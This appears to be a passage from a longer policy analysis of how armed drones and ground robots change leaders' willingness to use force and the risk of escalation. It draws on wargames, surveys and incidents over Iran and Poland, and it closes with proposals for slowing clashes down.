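In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) explain why armed drones might tempt leaders to use force more than earlier weapons did. Pilots used to have to fly lower to bomb more accurately, which exposed them to fire from the ground. A drone's pilot may be thousands of miles away, and the drone can watch a target for hours before striking. This reduces both the military deaths that erode support at home and the civilian deaths that make people at home and abroad less willing to back a war.

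American support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as casualties rose, and Walsh and Schulzke worry that drones remove this restraint on going to war. They contrast drones with nuclear weapons, which may have prevented wars by making them enormously destructive. Drones reduce a country's risk most when its enemies can neither shoot them down nor easily hurt it in other ways. The United States has mostly been in that position against militant groups since 2002.

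Economists use the term "moral hazard" for people taking more risks because they will not bear all the consequences. The MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg applies the idea to leaders with drones. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) describes drones as adding rungs to the "escalation ladder", the range of steps between doing nothing and full-scale war. He told MIT News that countries with drones are "increasing the range of situations in which leaders are willing to deploy military force" (*How drones are altering contemporary warfare*). About 100 countries now have military drones.

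Lin-Greenberg takes one example from his earlier dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019). He writes that Iran rarely violated Pakistan's airspace before it built up its drone fleet, although it had hundreds of crewed aircraft that could have scouted there. In 2017 Iran sent drones across the border several times, and Pakistani fighters shot one down in June. The timing fits the idea that drones made such flights acceptable to Iran's leaders, but its leaders may simply have become more interested in what was happening across the border.

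Replacing soldiers with robots does not remove every political restraint on using force. In *Beyond the Body Count* (2026), an opinion piece in Global Security Review, US Army Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau argues that saving soldiers could make it easier to start or prolong a war, but that public debate would then turn to lost equipment, debt and whether factories can replace what the army loses. These concerns are real, but they probably restrain leaders less than casualties do, because voters notice a shortage of missiles later than they notice deaths.

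Gartzke thinks people would still be harmed, and in a worse way. An enemy that finds no soldiers to kill can surrender or look for other people to hurt, such as political leaders, supply workers or civilians. In the village example, suppose the enemy would respond by bombing the capital, which would lower the value of the attack by 12, from 25 to 13. Ministers who foresaw the bombings would hold back, but ministers who thought only about their soldiers would mistakenly attack, and the bombings would harm civilians.

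Legislatures could make it harder for leaders to ignore such consequences. The Center for International Policy's *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, a review of Lin-Greenberg's book, proposes that Congress should have to renew permission for semi-autonomous lethal operations every two years. It also proposes that a named person be responsible for each lethal action, with the reasons on record. These rules would not stop a determined president, but they would force someone to defend a decision that might otherwise cause little debate.

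### Whether cheap force looks weak

Leaders also use the threat of force to get their way, and an opponent has to decide whether to believe them. A common view is that threats are most believable when leaders must give up or risk something to make them, because a bluffer would not do so. A government that sends soldiers to a border shows that it is prepared to lose some of them.

Gartzke argues that using robots can send the opposite message. It shows that a government is sensitive to casualties, and perhaps that it is fighting only because doing so now puts fewer of its soldiers at risk. Its opponent may conclude that a few deaths would make it give up. Gartzke points to Mogadishu in 1993, where Somali fighters killed 18 Americans and President Clinton then decided to withdraw. The Americans were on a raid by Rangers and other special operations troops, so sending elite soldiers does not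 necessarily convince an enemy that their government will stay.

If Gartzke is right, robots make leaders readier to attack and opponents less willing to back down. Both effects would lead to more fighting.

Zegart (2014), a political scientist at Stanford, disputes the idea that threats are most believable when they demand the most sacrifice from the government making them. A government may send troops to show its determination, then bring them home when the deaths mount. Drones are cheap enough to keep using, so a threat to use them for years is easier to believe. CISAC's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* lists two other advantages she sees: the near-certainty of precise punishment, which can wear down an enemy psychologically, and a shift in the war's burden on each side.

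Suppose, to illustrate the argument about endurance, that a government will give up once its losses reach 60 units. If it loses 10 units a month using troops and 2 using robots, it can last six months with troops and 30 with robots. An enemy able to hold out for a year would outlast the government if it used troops, but not if it used robots. Gartzke would probably reply that the enemy will adapt. If the enemy starts killing civilians and this adds 8 units a month, the government can last only six months even with robots.

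Zegart later surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that they considered costly signals less credible than scholars had assumed. Their views are useful because some of these officers will have to advise their governments on whether a threat is serious. But a survey cannot show how those governments would behave under attack.

Zegart's argument also depends on drones that can survive against a capable enemy, which she expected to exist soon. Ukrainian units lose ground robots so quickly that a government relying on such machines can keep fighting only while its factories can replace them. Her argument is therefore strongest for a rich country fighting an enemy that can destroy few of its machines and cannot easily attack its people.

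### What a fight between robots can settle

When human armies fight, both governments learn which side is stronger and how much suffering each will accept. According to Gartzke, a fight between robots would reveal much about strength but little about how much either side cares. Each side would lose only machines it had bought as expendable.

Suppose one country destroys all of its rival's robots. The rival can accept defeat or refuse and start building more. If it refuses, the winner must offer generous terms, destroy the factories or start killing people. Gartzke compares this with the air campaign of 1991, which wrecked much of Saddam Hussein's property but did not make him leave Kuwait. Iraqi forces withdrew only after coalition ground troops attacked.

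Gartzke therefore expects automation to make fighting more frequent and less decisive. Rivals might clash almost continuously at a low level, and countries might use force in places that previously were not important enough to risk lives over. He accepts that a robot battle could settle a dispute if neither side cared much about the outcome. But if both sides could work out the price of the likely losses, they would have good reason to make a deal without fighting.

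This argument is most convincing when machines have replaced almost everyone at the front. Robots in today's human-machine formations usually have infantry behind them, and an opponent who sees those soldiers advance learns that their government is willing to lose people.

### A small elite raid

Robots may change fewer decisions about elite raids than about ordinary attacks, because elite raids already carry little political risk. A raid puts few soldiers in danger, they have usually volunteered for such work, and the government may be able to keep the operation secret. Gartzke notes that politicians have long used elite troops to limit their country's exposure to casualties.

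Suppose destroying a radar is worth 30, and a raid to destroy it has a 70% chance of success and expected losses of 10. The raid's value is 0.7 × 30 − 10 = 11. If holding back is worth 5, leaders approve the raid even without robots. Robots that cut the expected losses to 7 raise the raid's value to 14 but don't change the decision.

Robots could change leaders' decision about a more dangerous raid. If the raid offered a gain of 21 but expected losses of 18, its net value would be only 3, and leaders would refuse it. Robots that cut the expected losses to 12 would raise the net value to 9. The extra raids would therefore tend to be ones that leaders previously thought too risky for the gain.

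Robots can also spoil a raid. They make noise, send radio signals and may leave wreckage that an enemy can show on television. If they reduced the chance of success in the first example from 70% to 50%, the raid would be worth 0.5 × 30 − 7 = 8, less than the 11 without them, so a sensible commander would leave them behind.

Applied to elite raids, the rival arguments make different predictions:

| Argument | Likely effect on elite raids |
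|---|---|
| Lower casualties weaken restraint (Walsh and Schulzke) | Little change in raids that leaders already approve, but more that are dangerous or have minor aims |
| Cheap force looks weak (Gartzke) | An openly acknowledged raid frightens the enemy less if only machines took part |
| Cheap force can last (Zegart) | One raid gains little, but the threat of a long series of raids becomes more believable |
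| Robot fights settle less (Gartzke) | Raids can still free a hostage or destroy a radar, but are less likely to make a government change its policy |

Secrecy weakens the arguments about threats, because an enemy that does not know which government attacked it cannot judge that government's determination. But it makes moral hazard worse, since voters cannot object to an operation they never hear about.

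### What the surveys found

Walsh and Schulzke tested some of these ideas in survey experiments that the polling company YouGov ran on Americans. They examined moral hazard and how drones affect attitudes to military casualties, different mission aims and harm to civilians. They concluded that drones had "important but nuanced effects" on support for force, which is a weaker finding than the common claim that drones simply make war popular.

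Lin-Greenberg's experiments are more useful here because they included ground troops. In the first, military officers and members of the public decided whether to launch an operation against a rogue state. The operation would use a drone, a crewed aircraft or ground forces, depending on the scenario. In the second, members of the public rated their approval of a mission, and Lin-Greenberg also varied its chance of success.

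Officers and the public were both more willing to support operations with drones, all else being equal, partly because drones put fewer of their own people at risk. But the public preferred crewed aircraft or ground troops with a high chance of success to drones with a lower chance. The model can produce the same preference. For an aim worth 100, troops with an 80% chance of success and a cost of 50 give a value of 30 (80 − 50), while drones with a 45% chance and a cost of 20 give 25 (45 − 20).

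These experiments are good evidence that people prefer to risk machines rather than soldiers and still care whether the mission works, but they are weaker evidence about wars. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that more senior officers or civilian officials make many of the real decisions. Voters also face no consequences for approving an imaginary mission, as leaders do when they order a real one.

Jungherr and colleagues ran a much larger survey in nine countries, but they asked how appropriate people found various military uses of AI, not whether they would support starting a war.

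The survey found that people with more favourable views of military force also approved more of military AI. Each point on a seven-point scale of hawkishness was associated with 0.17 points more support, after the researchers accounted for other attitudes. Belief in AI's benefits to society had a stronger association, at 0.45 points. The survey doesn't show that AI makes anyone more hawkish, because the researchers questioned respondents only once and did not vary what respondents read about a conflict.

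People who saw AI as riskier were also slightly more supportive, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. The researchers had expected the opposite. One explanation they offer is that people who think AI is dangerous may not want to leave it to their enemies. If so, people could accept military robots because they fear a rival's robots, even if they have no wish to fight. More countries would then end up in the third row of the first table, where both sides have robots.

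Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use, although the question described a defensive system. Britain was the only country where the average rating, 3.89, was below the scale's midpoint of 4. So voters may limit what kinds of robots an army can use without doing much to limit how often it uses the others.

### From aircraft to ground troops

Most of the evidence concerns aircraft. People's preference for risking machines rather than people probably carries over to the ground, since the families of ground troops fear for them too. But ground robots are likely to save a smaller share of the lives at risk than drones do. Walsh and Schulzke point out that the United States could lose its entire drone force without a single death. A robot-led assault on a village usually ends with riflemen searching the houses, and Ukraine probably still lost many soldiers in Operation Vivaldi.

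Ground troops also have to stay and hold what they capture. In the village example, the attack was worth 10 more than holding back once the ministers had robots. If holding the village reduces that advantage by 3 a month, it is gone by the fourth month. Leaders who expect a long occupation should therefore be less tempted to attack than leaders considering an air strike that will be over in minutes. The danger is greatest if they consider only the low-risk, robot-led assault and forget the months of guarding what it captured.

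Gartzke, however, distinguishes conquest, which does not need the loser's consent, from coercion, which does. Soldiers and robots can occupy a village whether or not its owner agrees, while bombing can only persuade the owner to give it up. His doubt about what robots can settle therefore applies less to seizing a village than to bombing a government into changing its policy. The owner may still fight to get the village back, and disputes over territory tend to be more violent than others.

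Gartzke expects ground forces to benefit most from automation. Controlling a hostile population takes many people, and he thinks this need for personnel helped end European colonialism and has discouraged conquest since. If cheap robots could patrol streets and guard borders, governments might find it worthwhile to occupy territory again.

Robots could make conquest easier in future, but current machines still need many operators and struggle to search buildings. An occupying army would also have to question people, settle disputes and tell a frightened family from an armed group. For now, robots are more likely to make leaders underestimate how hard an occupation will be than to make conquest easier.

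The existing experiments compare drones with aircrews or soldiers. To study human-machine formations, researchers would need to compare soldiers who have robots in front of them with soldiers who do not. They could describe the same village assault, with the same chance of success, to two groups of respondents, and include the robots in only one version. They could then ask both groups for approval again after telling them how many soldiers would have to stay and for how long. If the robots raised approval of the assault but not of the occupation, leaders could find it easier to get permission to start a ground war than to finish it.

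## How a clash could grow once machines are engaged

Suppose the ministers' attack on the border village has stalled halfway. The squad leader and her armed UGVs hold one side of the street, and the enemy's soldiers and robots hold the other side. Both governments want the fighting to stop there. There are four ways machines could affect whether it does: through how much anger a loss causes, how fast the shooting is, how each side explains a mistake, and how each side interprets a robot's movements.

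### A wrecked robot and a dead soldier

A border guard fires a rocket and destroys one of the UGVs. The squad leader reports the loss, and her government has to choose a response. The machine was expensive, but no soldier was killed or captured, so the government can settle for a protest more easily than if it had lost a rifleman.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this reasoning with aircraft. He recruited 28 people with military experience, divided them into seven teams and asked each team to advise an American commander. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally, and the wreckage falls on Katunian soil. Four teams, chosen at random, learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario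 was otherwise the same, and each team had 30 minutes to agree on a plan.

All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams in favour of striking were exactly the three that lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg considers seven games too few for statistics and puts more weight on what the players said. The drone teams joked about the loss ("Where do you bury the survivors?"), and one of them agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Their planned responses still included a show of force, fighter escorts for later flights and a threat to strike if it happened again.

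Two of the three teams that lost a crew also wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. A soldier's death can therefore lead to more troops crossing a border, while the loss of a drone usually did not. But one officer on a drone team thought a very sensitive aircraft might justify sending special operations forces, so a robot full of secret equipment may be harder to abandon than a cheap one.

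Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar shootdown. This time the pilot of the crewed aircraft was killed, captured or rescued, depending on the version. The officers chose harsher responses for the crewed aircraft than for the drone even when the pilot was rescued. Having a person aboard evidently matters even if nobody dies, so a rocket that hits a UGV beside a squad might be treated as an attack on the squad.

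Real events partly fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia took no visible action. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, as Lin-Greenberg recounts.

In June 2019 an Iranian missile destroyed an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Reuters (2019) reported that the two governments disagreed about whether the drone had been in Iranian airspace. President Trump prepared to strike three Iranian sites, then called off the attack. According to Fortune (2019), he said a general had told him that about 150 people would die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of a drone. DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019) reports that Trump said no aircraft had taken off, but a senior official quoted by USIP said planes were in the air.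 The United States retaliated with a cyberattack instead.

Trump also said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been in the drone. His account supports the idea that losing a machine makes restraint easier. But pressure to retaliate remained, since the loss still brought the United States close to an attack that might have killed 150 people.

In the village, the squad leader's override comes too late to save the wrecked UGV but could still affect what happens next. If a second UGV is set to return fire, she can stop it, and the clash may end with one broken robot. If it shoots the guard before she does, the other government will have a death to respond to, and may not show the restraint it would if only machines had been lost.

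### Guns that answer each other

Suppose each side has a gun that returns fire after 2 seconds unless someone stops it. The squad leader's gun fires at a shadow. The opposing gun returns fire at 2 seconds, hers fires again at 4, and the other fires again at 6. Her override takes 7 seconds, as in the earlier smoke example, so the two guns fire four bursts in total before hers stops.

An override lets a sergeant end an exchange of fire on her own by silencing her gun, provided the opposing gun only returns fire. But she has to do this while the other gun is still active, and if it can also choose new targets, she may leave her squad without protection. Soldiers on both sides therefore have a reason to wait for the other side to stop first.

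Political leaders have even less chance to intervene. The guns could fire 300 bursts during a 10-minute call to a minister, although one gun would probably be wrecked or out of ammunition long before then. Trump had time in 2019 to ask how many people a strike would kill, but no leader could ask that between bursts in the village. Leaders therefore have to decide beforehand whether the guns may return fire at all.

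A similar problem occurred in financial markets in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the value of American shares within minutes. Most of that value soon came back. An exchange can suspend trading, but nobody has the authority to switch off two armies' robots at once.

Some machines must react this fast to be useful. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, gives the example of active protection systems, which shoot down rockets before they hit a vehicle. It considers such defensive systems less likely than offensive ones to cause escalation, which is reasonable as long as they fire only at incoming rockets. An army could let its vehicles intercept rockets automatically and still require a person to approve any shot at whoever fired them.

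### A mistake that looks deliberate

A UGV's software mistakes a border guard's broom for a rifle, and the vehicle shoots him dead. The squad leader's government says the software failed. The other government cannot check this, and it knows that a country that had ordered the shooting might say the same. If it believes the killing was deliberate, it may shell the squad's base to deter another.

Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, defines inadvertent escalation more narrowly than many writers. He calls escalation accidental when nobody intended the event itself, as with the guard and the broom, and inadvertent when one side acts deliberately and the other finds the act more threatening than the first side expected. A soldier may be able to use an override to stop an accident, because she can see the machine doing something nobody wanted. But if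 her army deliberately sends a robot forward and the other side misreads the move, she sees nothing to correct, because the robot is doing what it should.

An override can't undo the guard's death, but the squad leader can still lock her guns, report immediately and save the video and software records. Locking the guns may help most, since the other side can see whether the shooting continues. An override can also cause the incident, if she unlocks a gun that the software had rightly blocked. Her government will then find it even harder to blame a malfunction.

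The Russian drones that entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025 show how hard it is to establish intent. Poland reported at least 19 breaches of its airspace, according to DW. The Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk put the number of drones at 21, and that Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three. Poland called the flights an act of aggression, while the Russian military said it had not planned to strike targets there, according to Meduza. Many of the drones seem to have been Gerberas, which are cheap and can carry explosives or serve as decoys, and it was unclear at first whether any were armed.

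Nineteen drones are harder to explain as an accident than one or two. But wreckage can show who made a drone without showing whether its owner meant it to cross the border. Poland could respond without settling that question. It asked its NATO allies for formal consultations, and Tusk told parliament that this was the closest Poland had been to open conflict since the Second World War. He also said he had "no reason to believe we're on the brink of war", according to The Independent's *What are Gerbera drones?* (2025). NATO initially reported no change in its military posture, but two days later it announced a new operation to protect its eastern flank.

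Nobody died in Poland, which made a limited response easier. Debris, probably from a missile that a NATO aircraft had fired, damaged a house near Lublin. If it had killed a family, Tusk would have faced much more pressure to retaliate, even though Russian intentions would have been the same.

### Robots as messengers

Armies also use movements to send messages. The squad leader's government might move three UGVs 200 m forward to show that it will defend the village. For the reasons Gartzke gives, her opponents could see this as weakness, since no soldier has taken a risk. They could also see it as the start of an assault, because human-machine formations send robots ahead when they attack.

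Withdrawals are ambiguous too. If a government pulls out its soldiers but leaves its robots, it may be trying to calm things down, but the other side may suspect that it is moving its people to safety before a bombardment. A robot that drives back because it has lost its radio link could also look like a concession, until the link returns and the robot comes forward again.

If something the robot does by itself sends the wrong message, the squad leader can break this chain by halting it before it goes too far. She can also stop her guns from reacting when an opponent backs away, a gesture that software may miss. RAND thinks machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially those meant to reduce tension. But her override has no effect on how leaders in the opposing capital interpret her government's decision to send the UGVs. They may not know that a person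 has stopped the machine.

### RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) examined these problems in a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. China was the strongest power in the region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All of them had AI and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives this account of what happened:

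1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision system, with little effect.
2. Japan and the United States held a large exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched.
3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of it, and the blockade failed.
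4. China then used submarines and drones to keep civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at both fleets. The fleets suffered casualties and withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

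The Americans said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. The first human deaths, she said, "really raised the temperature". Her comment fits Lin-Greenberg's results, but the game also shows that the loss of machines alone can lead to an attack on people. China may have thought that sinking an uncrewed ship and shooting down uncrewed aircraft carried little risk, but Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed submarine.

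The study then considered who makes the decisions and who is physically present. Sasakawa summarises its conclusions about the first two arrangements in this table, and the conclusions about the last two follow from the same reasoning.

| Who mainly decides | Who is mainly present | Risk of escalation | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Machines | Lower | Lower |
| Machines | People | Higher | Higher |
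| People | People | Lower than when machines decide | Higher, because people may die |
| Machines | Machines | Higher than when people decide | Lower, unless the fight spreads to people |

In the game, Japan and the United States were closest to the first arrangement and China to the second. The first was safer but put Japan and the United States at a military disadvantage, because they mostly reacted while China chose when to escalate. Commanders who fear losing the initiative will be tempted to give their machines more autonomy.

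A human-machine formation can move between these arrangements during a single assault. While remotely operated UGVs cross a field alone, people make the decisions and only machines are on the ground. Riflemen then follow the UGVs into the houses. If the squad leader has by then set the guns to fire unless she stops them, software is making some of the decisions with soldiers in the line of fire, which is the most dangerous arrangement. This change could happen within a few minutes, when she has the least time to watch a screen.

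### What a wargame can show

A wargame can show that a chain of events is plausible and why the players let it happen, but not how likely that chain is. Players know that nobody will really die, and Lin-Greenberg warns that the low stakes may make them take more risks than they would in a crisis.

His games and RAND's have different weaknesses. He changed only whether the aircraft had a crew, so he could tell what difference the crew made, but his teams had no opponent and the games stopped after one response. In RAND's game, opponents reacted to each other over several rounds. But RAND ran no matching game without autonomous systems, so the result cannot show that machines caused the escalation. Different players might have ignored the cargo ship or fought over the destroyer.

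Neither study was about ground robots. Another RAND game, reported in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), included remotely operated and autonomous combat vehicles in company-level battles, but it looked at how well they fought rather than how a clash might grow. Studies of language models playing national leaders, such as *Human vs. Machine* (2024), test a different decision from the one a soldier or minister faces when a robot is under fire.

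The incidents over Iran and Poland also involved aircraft, and restraint may be harder on the ground. Shooting down a drone at high altitude is unlikely to hurt anyone on the drone's side, but a rocket aimed at a UGV in a street can kill the riflemen behind it. Losing a ground robot may also mean losing the ground it was guarding, which a government may care about more than the machine.

### More clashes, each of them smaller

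If destroying a machine draws little retaliation, it becomes a low-risk way to test an opponent. Lin-Greenberg accepts this, and reports that players in another of his wargames were more willing to attack a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation.

CIMSEC's *U.S.-China Tensions and How Unmanned Military Craft Raise the Risk of War* raises the same concern about uncrewed ships and aircraft. It describes how Chinese sailors in a small boat seized an American underwater survey glider about 100 km off the Philippines. A crewed vessel would be much harder to seize so casually. Ground robots could be seized the same way, since a few soldiers could tow one away at night.

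Poland may be another case. Earlier incursions had involved one or two drones at a time. Buchanan Ponczek and Linnainmäki (2025), in *Russia's drone incursions*, call the flights of September 2025 a test for Poland, Europe and NATO, and argue that a weak response would embolden Russia. If so, restraint could keep one incident small but encourage another. But a strong response can mean firing expensive missiles at cheap drones. Poland shot down only the four drones it considered a threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Downplays Drone Incursion on Poland*, which describes using such missiles on decoys as wasteful.

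Replacing soldiers with robots can raise the risk of serious fighting even if each clash becomes less likely to grow, because there may be more clashes. Suppose a border has two clashes between soldiers a year, each with a 5% chance of growing into serious fighting. The chance of serious fighting that year is about 10%. If robots replace the soldiers and each clash has only a 1% chance of growing, but there are 20 clashes a year, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With fewer than about ten robot clashes a year, the risk would be lower than with soldiers.

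This calculation assumes that each clash has no effect on the next. In practice, the two sides might get used to losing robots, which would lower the risk, or the losses might mount until one government decided it had to stop them. Lin-Greenberg expects a country with few drones to reach that point sooner.

Small advances can also add up. If a country moves its robots forward by 50 m in each of the 20 clashes, it gains a kilometre in a year, although no single move seemed worth a war. The other government may eventually try to retake the whole kilometre at once, which would require soldiers.

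### Ways to slow a clash down

The simplest measure is to give machines slower default settings near a border. An army could require a soldier's approval for every shot at a person within 2 km of the border, or make its guns pause before returning fire. This would help most when guns on both sides are firing at each other, because the squad leader could decide before the second burst. But an opponent cannot see the setting, and a commander could change it in seconds, so neither side can be sure that the other's guns are as slow as its own. Soldiers may also die in an ambush while waiting for approval.

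A government could also keep soldiers among the robots. Sacks cites the American strategist Glenn Snyder, who compared troops abroad to a "plate-glass window" that an attacker has to break, which would bring their country into the fight. The United States sent an army brigade to West Berlin in 1961 partly for this purpose. RAND's game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing some crewed forces with machines might not look like a weaker commitment. Soldiers on the spot can also talk to the other side and notice when it backs away. But if deterrence fails, some of them will probably die, and their deaths will put their government under pressure that losing robots might not have created.

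Hotlines between commanders or capitals are most useful after a mistake or a puzzling movement. The squad leader's government could call within minutes, admit that its gun killed the guard and say it has locked the others. The call is more believable if the guns have stopped firing. Hotlines are too slow to stop guns that return fire within seconds, and they work only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the balloon had no one aboard.

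Armies could also mark robots or announce how much freedom the robots have. Sacks imagines a naval blockade in which the defender announces in advance that its autonomous vessels will fire on any ship that comes too close. He thinks the arrangement is most stable when the weapons behave as promised and the attacker believes the announcement. If the weapons are unreliable, the announcement is a bluff, and an attacker that misses or doubts it may come too close without expecting a response. In RAND's game, some players used autonomous settings to show determination, but China's only reaction to the autonomous missile defences was to watch.

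On land, a machine that always fires at anyone crossing such a line would also kill farmers and lost patrols who wander across it. If the gun's owner announces that no person can stop it, an enemy may be able to provoke a shooting with a decoy and then blame the owner. Marking robots as remotely operated would be safer, but the other side would have to trust the label.

Existing international rules give little help. Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander at the Washington research centre CNAS, ran a wargame about a future South China Sea crisis in which the United States and China both had many uncrewed craft. He found that current sea and air rules often assume a crew, for example by requiring lookouts at all times, or do not cover uncrewed craft at all (Breaking Defense, 2024).

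Two governments could start by agreeing to keep armed ground robots a set distance from their border, such as 500 m. Each side can check where the other's robots are much more easily than it can check their software. In a disputed village, the governments would first have to agree on where the border is.
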